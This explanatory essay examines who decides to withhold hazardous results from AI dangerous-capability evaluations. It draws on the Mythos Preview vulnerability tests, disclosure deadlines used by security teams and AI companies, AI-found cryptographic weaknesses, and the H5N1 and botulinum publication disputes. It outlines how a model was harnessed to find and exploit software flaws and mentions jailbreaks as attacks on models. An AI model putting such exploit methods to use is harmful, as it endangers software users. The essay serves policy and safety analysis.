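# Who Decides to Withhold Dangerous Results from AI Capability Evaluations

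## What an evaluation produces and what can be withheld

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before a release, and government institutes and independent organisations (outside evaluators) run others. The results influence whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards. Companies publish some of them in documents called model reports or system cards.

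Some test results could help an attacker, so somebody has to decide how much the public sees, and whoever decides may have other interests at stake. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluator METR could share its top-level conclusions in November 2026, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, redacted most of the supporting evidence because that evidence could help rival developers.

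### A model that hunts for software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at breaking into software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tested it. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could take advantage of, and an exploit is working code that does so.

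The researchers put a program and its source code into a container, an environment sealed off from the internet, and prompted the model with a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to check. It then either reported no bug or wrote a report with a demonstration exploit and steps to reproduce the bug. Before the search, the team had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain something interesting, then assigned separate copies of the model to different files, starting with the highest-ranked. A final copy read each report and judged whether the bug was real and worth attention.

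Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos Preview produced 181. It also found bugs in current software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The batch of a thousand runs that found it cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues report thousands more vulnerabilities that they believe are of high or critical severity. Software maintainers had not yet fixed more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found, so the researchers described most of them vaguely or left them out.

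A model can do well on published flaws because it saw the solutions in training. Testing on live software can rule out that explanation, since the model may find a zero-day, a flaw that nobody knew about before. The most convincing version of the test therefore also leaves the testers with dangerous information.

### What makes true information hazardous

The usual vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He leaves aside harm from false information.

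He distinguishes several ways the information can travel, and three of them matter for AI tests. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which is enough for a capable person to work out the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible prompts someone to work on it. An attention hazard arises even when the facts are already public, because there are countless ways to do damage and pointing out a potent one saves an adversary from searching for it.

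Exploit code for an unpatched bug is clearly a data hazard. The news that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning is closer to an idea hazard. Any warning that this is now possible reveals the idea, whatever else is redacted. Anthropic published the news anyway, arguing that defenders needed to start securing important systems before comparable models became widely available. Bostrom's paper doesn't settle whether that was the right decision, because it catalogues harms and deliberately does not weigh them against benefits.

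Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### The layers of a result

The result of an evaluation has at least seven layers, which differ a good deal in how useful they are to the public and to an attacker. People often speak of publishing or withholding "the result" as if it were one object.

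| Layer | In the Mythos Preview case | Value to the public | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact that a test took place | Anthropic tested for flaw-finding | Evidence that somebody looked | A hint about what experts fear |
| Headline conclusion | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser | Warning, and grounds for policy | Proof that the approach works |
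| Scores | 181 working Firefox exploits against 2 | Comparison across models and over time | A guide to which model to use |
| Methods | Container, prompt, file ranking, checking step | Means of judging whether the test was any good | A procedure to copy |
| Test questions | The programs and flaws set as tasks | Others can rerun the test | Little if the flaws are fixed, a target list if they are not |
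| Transcripts | Full record of the model's steps | Signs of cheating, luck or misunderstanding | The route to the flaw |
| Working artefacts | Exploits and detailed bug reports | Maintainers need them for repairs; most other people do not | A weapon |

The hazard tends to grow towards the bottom of the table, but for methods it varies. Carlini and colleagues could publish their method because it was short and generic. When testers study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, the method is itself the attack. Publishing it in full would give the public a step-by-step playbook, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED).

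Readers still badly need the methods. If a company reports that its model failed a test for a dangerous capability, the model may lack the capability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) calls a missed capability a false negative and an overestimated one a false positive. Readers can't rule out either error without knowing how the testers ran the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, says a report should include, among other things, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the techniques used to draw out the model's best performance, the number of runs and the grading method. Most of these items look harmless to publish, so it is hard to justify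 leaving them out on the grounds that they are hazardous.

Scores are even safer to publish, but they convey less. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range expected on similar questions, is 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

Test questions can be harmless or dangerous, and when the test involves software, the testers can partly choose which. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mythos Preview did on ExploitBench, an academic benchmark built from 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gained the highest level of control, running code of its own choosing, on 21 of them. Anthropic ran its own models and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's academic creators, who verified them. Outside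 experts could therefore check a strong claim about exploit-writing without exposing any unpatched bugs.

ExploitBench is only a partial substitute for the April test. It gives the model the vulnerable program and the patch, so it measures how well the model writes exploits but reveals little about how well it finds flaws. Because the flaws are old, the model may also remember them from training. Biology rarely offers a similar option, because an accurate answer about making a weapon can't be patched the way software can. For question sets with such answers, ISED recommends publishing how the evaluators built and validated them, with some metadata and perhaps synthetic examples in place of the real questions.

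Publishing one layer can also reveal another. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of models searching for vulnerabilities, leaves out verbatim blocks of the text given to the models because those blocks list the target's endpoints, the addresses where the software accepts requests.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the headline conclusion would not be enough for most people, at least for the risk of losing control of AI. The science of that risk is young and has no settled methods of measurement, and in her view safety standards cannot develop while everyone depends on judgments they cannot inspect. The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities wherever experts still disagree about what a test result means.

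### Reasons that have little to do with attackers

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard does not specify who suffers the harm. His typology includes a competitiveness hazard (a competitor learns something and grows stronger), an intellectual property hazard and an embarrassment hazard. A company could therefore correctly call its training recipe an information hazard, but doing so would give a commercial interest some of the seriousness associated with pathogens and exploits. It is clearer to reserve "information hazard" for danger to the public and to call the other reasons by their own names.

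One reason to withhold test questions, even harmless ones, is to keep the test usable. If evaluators publish their questions, the questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. ISED calls this contamination and thinks that only withholding a large proportion of the questions reduces the risk substantially.

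Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not sharing everything relevant to safety: some information could be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. A finding that a certain way of using AI speeds up research might also help a competitor, even if no court would call it a trade secret.

Once a government has formally classified information, disclosing it can be a crime, regardless of how dangerous the person holding it thinks it is.

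A company may also want to withhold a result because it is embarrassing, for example if it shows that a model is less safe than the company said or that the company tested it carelessly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues list reputational damage from the exposure of worrying model behaviour among the risks a company runs when it opens its models to outside evaluators. A company is very unlikely to give embarrassment as its reason for a redaction, and readers of the redacted report have no direct way to rule it out.

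The reason for withholding something matters partly because different reasons stop applying at different times. A software flaw loses most of its danger as users install the fix. Test questions no longer need to be hidden once evaluators retire the test, and a trade secret lasts until rivals catch up. There can also be two reasons to withhold the same passage, as when the transcript of an exploit reveals the company's internal tools. Withholding that passage as hazardous, even honestly, also protects a commercial interest, and only someone who has read it can tell which reason explains the decision.

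### From full publication to silence

ISED's default is to maximise transparency, with exceptions for sensitive details. The mildest exception is to delay publication. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the details of their withheld findings within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the affected party. In the meantime, they published cryptographic commitments, which are strings computed from the withheld documents, so that readers can later check that nobody altered them.

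Evaluators can redact part of what an evaluation produces and publish the rest. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* withholds the identity of the software project it examined, file paths and attack code, but releases redacted prompts and aggregate results. The findings themselves are to go to the project's maintainers.

Under managed access, vetted people can see the sensitive material on certain conditions. ISED envisions giving this access to governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies. McCaslin and colleagues would also have the developer give the hazardous details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and print that party's statement in its report so that the public learns something too. Anthropic also applied managed access to Mythos Preview itself, releasing it first to a limited group of industry partners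 and open-source developers under the name Project Glasswing. This restricts access to the capability, unlike the other measures, which only limit information about it.

A tester can also share a finding only with the party able to act on it, which may be a developer or a government. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tested models on real vulnerabilities that were not public and disclosed those vulnerabilities privately. The paper acknowledges that this keeps other scientists from fully rerunning the work while disclosure is pending.

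The last option is to withhold even the fact that an evaluation took place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) studies reviews in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access much like an employee's. It sets out four levels of public disclosure: no information about the review, a statement that it occurred, a summary report and a detailed report. Stating that a review occurred adds almost no hazard, and it makes a large difference to outsiders, who need to know about a review before they can ask for its report.

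### Five questions about the power to decide

Asking who decides to withhold a result usually brings up several people, because the power comes in parts. Five questions separate them.

1. Who judges the hazard? For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the test, assessed the danger and wrote the public account. Elsewhere the judge may be an outside evaluator, a journal editor or an official.

2. Who can redact, and who can veto? A redaction right is the power to remove passages from a report before publication. A veto right is the power to stop the report altogether. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would give the developer a narrow redaction right and leave editorial control with the evaluator, so that a finding cannot disappear merely for being unfavourable.

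3. Is there a deadline? Without one, a delay can become permanent secrecy though nobody ever chose that.

4. Who hears an objection? An evaluator who thinks a redaction unjustified needs somewhere to take the complaint. For serious or unresolved safety concerns, Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe routes that run from no formal procedure, through a senior employee responsible for safety, to a board of directors or a government body. Disputes over redactions could follow the same routes, although a senior employee of the company that made the redaction is an odd choice of judge.

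5. Who outside learns that something is missing? A redaction statement is a published note that material was removed, by whom, and whether the conclusions depend on it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to indicate at least that last part. A reader without such a note will naturally take what remains for the whole report.

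## How security researchers decide when to disclose a software flaw

Security researchers had to answer most of these questions long before AI models could find bugs. Someone who finds a flaw in another organisation's software has information that would help an attacker, and the organisation may prefer that nobody else hears about it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public once it is fixed or a deadline passes.

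### From private report to publication

A researcher who finds a flaw first confirms that it is real, often by writing a small demonstration that triggers it. The researcher then reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software, or to the maintainers of open source software, who are often volunteers. Whoever receives the report acknowledges it, reproduces the problem, writes a fix and releases it as an update. Finally, the researcher publishes the details, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

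When a vendor never replies or a flaw affects many vendors at once, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre analyses the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to reach the vendor. It plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt at contact. Other finders tell an unresponsive vendor that they plan to publish, then do so on their own.

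A few people outside the vendor usually learn of the flaw before the public does. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre may tell trusted experts, its sponsors, other vendors and any operators of critical infrastructure it believes are at risk. If the vendor disputes the centre's assessment, the centre publishes the vendor's statement alongside its own.

### Who controls the deadline

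CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day rule in October 2000 and still applies it, whether or not a patch exists. Evidence that attackers are using the flaw usually shortens the period. The need to change a technical standard or the core of an operating system lengthens it. CERT/CC negotiates dates with vendors, but it makes the final decision and may choose not to publish.

CERT/CC defends having a deadline because, in its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible way to publish them often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. It considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter period would help.

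When the finder of a flaw sets a deadline, the flaw is published once it passes unless the finder agrees to wait. The vendor can ask for more time but can't veto publication. Without a deadline, a vendor can keep the flaw secret by ignoring the report or promising a fix next month, and the finder has to justify going public. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes a 2015 dispute between Google and Microsoft over this issue, after Google applied a rigid 90-day limit and published a flaw.

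Researchers can also give up the decision about when to disclose a flaw by agreeing to a company's terms. Some companies accept reports only through programmes that forbid publication. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the security firm VulnCheck refuses to join such programmes and gives vendors 120 days before disclosure, with no extensions.

Google's limit came from Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including that of Google's competitors. Its older notice to vendors, reproduced in Google Project Zero (2019), gave them 90 days to release a fix. If they met the deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing its report, so that users could install the update. If they missed it, the team published the report immediately.

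In July 2025 Google's Project Zero began a trial of announcing its reports early. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). Big Sleep, Google's project for finding flaws with AI, joined the trial. Project Zero was still updating its public list, *Reporting Transparency*, in November 2026. The list has an entry for a flaw in Apple's macOS frameworks, reported on 30 October 2026 and due for publication by 28 January 2027. The entry is little help to an attacker, since everyone already assumes that macOS has undiscovered bugs, but it lets Apple's customers ask what happened to the report.

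On 13 November 2026 Project Zero changed the rule again. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that the team now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not a fix exists, and has dropped the extra 30 days. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. One reason is that attackers can use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after the patch protects few people. Another is that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

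Vendors objected that cutting the limit abruptly would put unfixed flaws in attackers' hands. They also expected it to distort their priorities, because staff would fix bugs with a public deadline before more serious ones from other sources. Some vendors might decide they could never meet the limit and stop trying. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some short-term benefit, so the team is reducing the limit in stages. The case for reducing it at all depends on how often attackers find the same bug during the waiting period, and the announcement gives no figures for that.

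### AI companies as finders

A company whose model finds flaws in other people's software faces the same decision as Project Zero, but with many more flaws to report. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, nearly all the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. For one bug in a program that runs virtual machines, Carlini and colleagues withheld even the program's name.

Anthropic paid outside security contractors to check reports before sending them, so that false alarms would not overwhelm maintainers. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. If that rate held, over a thousand of the remaining flaws would be critical.

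A public ledger now lists these findings, each with its cryptographic commitment, or hash. Anthropic (2026) publishes only the hash and a date until a maintainer has received the report. It then adds the severity, and it names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. Project Zero names the product within a week. Anthropic's caution is easier to defend for a small open-source project than it would be for Apple, because attackers who learned that a capable model had found a serious flaw in a little-examined library would know where to point their own model. However, people who depend on the library do not know that they are waiting for a fix.

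Anthropic also decided who could use the model, Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic did not plan a general release. Since October 2026 it has run a three-tier programme through which security professionals can apply for access to its most capable models. The company suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right place for work on this scale.

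At first, the partners worked under confidentiality agreements. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic relaxed the restrictions in May 2026, and that some observers thought its caution was partly marketing. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that the partners had asked for the agreements. If so, some of the organisations whose products might contain the flaws helped decide how much the public heard about them.

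In June 2026, Anthropic's policy promised to publish flaws after 90 days. That month, Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed that limit and were still unpublished, with 168 more due to reach it within a month. He also thought the policy contradicted itself, because one part promised details as soon as a patch appeared and another promised them 45 days after the patch.

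The backlog of overdue findings remained in November. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws were past the deadline and unpublished. It gave the software's maintainers another 30 days and promised to publish after that. A disclosure deadline puts pressure on the vendor but does not compel the finder to publish. Project Zero has a reputation for publishing on the day a deadline expires, which a company new to the practice still has to build.

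The same announcement shortened the limits for flaws reported from 1 January 2027, on the grounds that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. A year earlier, OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from AI's progress. According to its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company reports flaws privately first and leaves its timelines open-ended by default, because it expected models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, that might take longer to fix properly. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in open-source and commercial software, including those its AI agents find.

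The facts behind the two arguments are compatible. Complicated bugs take longer to fix, and they may also be easier than before for someone else to find. But an open-ended timeline gives the vendor back much of the power that a deadline takes away. This issue has already come up in testing. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws on its own during its evaluation. If those flaws were in other organisations' software, OpenAI's default set no date for telling the public.

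| Finder | Time from report to publication | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Shorter if attackers are using the flaw, longer if a standard must change |
| Project Zero | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | Separate Google policy if attackers are using the flaw; rare exceptions |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw |
| Anthropic | 90 days; for reports from January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; 14-day extension on request |
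| OpenAI | Open-ended by default | OpenAI's judgement in each case |

### More flaws than maintainers can fix

All these rules depend on somebody having time to read the report. An early sign that this could become a problem came when Anthropic tested a Claude model on Firefox. While its researchers were checking and submitting the first bug, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each item. A volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings, without a professional security team like Mozilla's, could hardly make the same offer.

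By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws, according to the company. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic and these firms had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and fixed 629, about one in eight of those sent. Even that number overstates how well users are protected, because people may not have installed the fixes.

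The queue is also growing. By May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Garrity put the number of candidates at that point at 23,019 and estimated that clearing them at the pace up to then would take about 2.4 years. Between May and November, the number of candidates rose by nearly 15,000 and the number of reports by about 3,500. Many candidates will prove to be false alarms, duplicates or trivial bugs, so the true backlog is smaller than the gap between candidates and reports.

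Companies respond by limiting how many reports they send at once. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch of reports to a single project, and it includes a suggested patch when it can. More than half of its reports so far have gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and these may contain false alarms.

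Pacing reports is considerate, but it can keep flaws secret indefinitely. The deadline starts only when the finder sends the report, so a flaw still waiting for review has no deadline, and the vendor does not know about it. Shortening the limit from 90 days to 30 does not change this. The company gives priority to checking the candidates it rates most severe, so who gets protected first depends on those ratings.

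### Weaknesses in cryptography

A patch can repair a mistake in a program, but some weaknesses are in the mathematics that many programs share. AI systems found several of these weaknesses in 2026, and the companies handled them very differently.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was evaluating for future use. Birch (2026) writes in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, it reduced the operations needed to recover a secret key from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. Because HAWK was still a candidate, NIST could drop it from the competition.

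Google DeepMind's November results concerned RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing data that relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Its agents, working with cryptographers, found methods that need less computation to forge signatures made with old 1024-bit keys and to factor those keys. Google made the findings public. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, so anyone still using the short ones had a safe replacement. The attack is also laborious. Antipov (2026), in the Russian trade report *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, describes a 3.5-fold saving in computation and four billion requests for a single forgery.

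On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes their statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld nearly all the details, including their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods that rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

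The partial announcement created its own problems. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how people guessed at the missing details. The chief executive of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier passed on a report that one curve, P-256, was broken. A former NSA official thought everyone was reading too much into the announcement. Soghoian worries that the panic will lead to a rushed migration that breaks important systems. Naming the affected algorithms would have helped organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers which mathematics to study. The companies still did not name the algorithms in their later statement.

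### Applying these rules to capability evaluations

When a capability evaluation finds specific bugs, coordinated disclosure applies unchanged, and Anthropic used it for the bugs in the Mythos results. Some of its features would also suit the rest of an evaluation. An outside evaluator could set a date on which it will publish its report unless it agrees to wait. It could announce at the start which model it is testing and when it expects to publish, much as Project Zero does with flaws. It could also print a company's reply next to any finding the company disputes, as CERT/CC offers to do for vendors.

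A jailbreak is a borderline case. Researchers can report it to the developer, who can retrain the model or filter the prompt. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposed a similar process for risks in models generally, with developers disclosing significant risks and remedies to one another. A competitor might then hear of a danger well before the public does.

This disclosure scheme is a poor fit for a model's general ability to find flaws or to guide work on a pathogen. In software security, the finder and the vendor are usually different organisations, which is why the finder's deadline puts pressure on the vendor. An AI company testing its own model is both finder and vendor, and no outsider has a deadline to hold it to. The company can restrict access to its model or add safeguards, but it cannot remove the same ability from a competitor's model. A waiting period also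 would not make instructions for a weapon safer, because no patch would follow.

Disclosure policies already make exceptions for problems of this kind. CERT/CC allows more time when a standard has to change, and Anthropic negotiates a separate timeline for such flaws. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in the design of computer processors. The cryptographic findings of December 2026 are the most extreme case so far, because whole industries have to replace the mathematics they rely on. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to replacements in the first half of 2027 and have set no date for publishing the methods.

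## How biosecurity researchers decide what to publish

Biologists have long had to decide what to publish without being able to count on a quick fix like a software patch, because a vaccine against a more dangerous virus may take years. Scientists call such research dual-use, because the same knowledge can help people prevent a disease or cause one. The argument over publishing it reached a crisis in late 2011 over two papers on bird flu.

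### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of influenza rarely passes between people, but it often kills those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Nobody knew whether the virus could spread easily among humans. The US government paid several groups to find out, and two of them produced forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research.

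Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin built a hybrid of H5N1 and the virus that caused the 2009 flu pandemic. The hybrid spread between ferrets in separate cages but did not kill them, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam passed a modified H5N1 virus from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Kawaoka sent his paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Fouchier his to the American journal *Science*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both groups, did not know how sensitive the results were until the papers were ready.

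The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed both papers in October 2011. It valued the main finding, that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, because health officials needed to know that such a pandemic was possible. But it feared that the details would let someone else make the virus. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board therefore wanted the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods and other details that would enable misuse. The board also asked the government to find a way to give the missing parts to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them.

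The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) passed the board's request on to the authors and journals. It had no authority over either journal, and it had once failed to persuade another journal not to publish a sensitive paper. Both journals chose to wait anyway. Many leading flu researchers, including Kawaoka and Fouchier, also agreed to pause experiments of this kind until January 2013.

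### Why nobody could share the missing details

The plan depended on a distribution system that did not exist. Somebody would have had to store the withheld methods, decide which scientists in which countries could read them, and penalise anyone who passed them on. Scientists also discuss unpublished results at seminars and conferences, so some of the information might already have spread too far to control.

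In February 2012 the WHO brought together a small group of influenza and public health experts to discuss the problem. They considered publishing redacted papers and sharing the removed details through a restricted channel, but recognised that such a channel would be hard to set up and regulate quickly, according to The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012). The group preferred full publication, after a review of the safety issues and an effort to explain the research to the public.

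The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework made it even harder to restrict access. Under this international agreement, countries share samples of flu viruses and expect a share of the benefits from research on them. The WHO group worried that countries that had supplied samples might see secret results as a breach of that bargain and stop sharing samples. Withholding the methods could then have weakened the flu monitoring that the research was meant to improve.

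HHS considered a restricted channel but eventually rejected it as infeasible for these two papers. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome the obstacles, since the government already vets scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. But that would have taken time, and the papers were already finished and waiting at the journals.

The journals disagreed about how to handle sensitive results in future. *Science* supported an international system for sharing them with people who need them. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured full publication. Its editors then concluded that they would not consider redacting key details from any paper or restricting them to selected readers. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, was uncomfortable with having the final say on such decisions and thought somebody else should have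 it.

### The board reverses itself

The NSABB met again in private on 29 and 30 March 2012. Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers and clarified their results. The members also saw unpublished data on the spread of the virus and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

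The majority thought the mutations in Fouchier's paper did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper would not help an attacker in the near term. The minority thought the altered viruses seemed about as harmful as the original strain, and that the paper would be directly useful for misuse.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected knowledge of the mutations to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that redaction would make the United States look as if it were hiding useful information from other countries. The minority replied that existing monitoring could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread, and that looking for the laboratory's mutations might distract people from more important ones in nature.

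Outsiders could not settle the dispute, because some of the evidence was secret and the board did not rank its reasons. One dissenting member wrote to the NIH that a flawed process had led to flawed decisions, and the NIH replied. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. The Dutch government was still reviewing Fouchier's research, which was also subject to Dutch law. The two papers appeared in full in May and June 2012, according to CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

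The board again asked the government for a secure way to share sensitive findings, even as it reversed itself. It expected results unsuitable for wide release to emerge soon.

### A toxin that seemed to have no antidote

In the next well-known case, a year later, the scientists withheld the data, this time on their own initiative. Researchers at the California Department of Public Health had studied a baby with botulism, a paralysing illness caused by a bacterial toxin. The available antitoxins did not seem to block the toxin from this baby's bacteria, and the researchers reported it in 2013 as the first new type in more than 40 years. They left out its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin before an antidote existed.

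The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* made an exception to its rule that authors must deposit such sequences in a public database. Fouchier asked why the researchers could not wait to publish until they had an antitoxin. The journal's deputy editor answered that the scientific community needed to know about the toxin, the health reporter Helen Branswell wrote in *Scientific American*. The journal planned to add the sequence once someone had developed an antitoxin, but it set no date.

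It was unclear even who had made the decision. A commentary in the journal reported that a US government committee had reviewed and approved the papers. Korch (2014) denied this on behalf of HHS in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*. Officials had spoken with one of the authors but had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. Readers of the commentary would have believed that the government supported a decision that the authors and the journal had made.

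The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years to receive the bacterial strain, according to GBH's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014). When its scientists and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested the toxin, the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile blocked it. Susan Maslanka, the study's lead author, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, that the California team had used an older antitoxin, which might have been weaker, though she called this a guess.

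The toxin was less alarming than it first seemed, but still somewhat unusual. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, describes it as a hybrid of two known types that existing antitoxins neutralise much less efficiently than they do the standard toxins.

Paul Keim, a geneticist who had once chaired the NSABB, thought the case had gone well in some respects, since the researchers had noticed the hazard themselves and the journal had published the warning without the dangerous data. But he objected to withholding the sequence from everyone. Other laboratories could have received it under a confidentiality agreement and used it to study the toxin and work on countermeasures. Instead, scientists had to determine the sequence again. Keim suggested giving such data to a third party with no competing interest, or setting a deadline for releasing it.

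The sequence was withheld because of a laboratory result that might have been wrong, and withholding it made that result harder for others to check. Similarly, if AI testers overestimate what a model can do and withhold the evidence as too dangerous, few people will be able to find the mistake.

Food and Drug Administration scientists published the sequence in December 2014, after the CDC told them that an existing antitoxin seemed to work. No published study had yet reported this, so for a few months the supposedly dangerous sequence was public while the evidence that had made its release acceptable was not.

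### US oversight moves to the start of research

By the time a paper reaches a journal, the scientists have done the experiment and colleagues may know the result. The NSABB argued in 2012 that officials should deal with the risks much earlier, and US policy has since moved in that direction.

Under an older presidential directive, unclassified basic research could circulate freely, and the government was supposed to classify any result it needed to restrict. On 28 March 2012, the day before the NSABB's second meeting began, the White House added a policy for federally funded research. Agencies had to check research on listed dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven types of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful or resistant to treatment. When an agency found one, it agreed with the researchers on a plan to reduce the risk, which could cover how to publish the results. If the plan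 was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop funding it.

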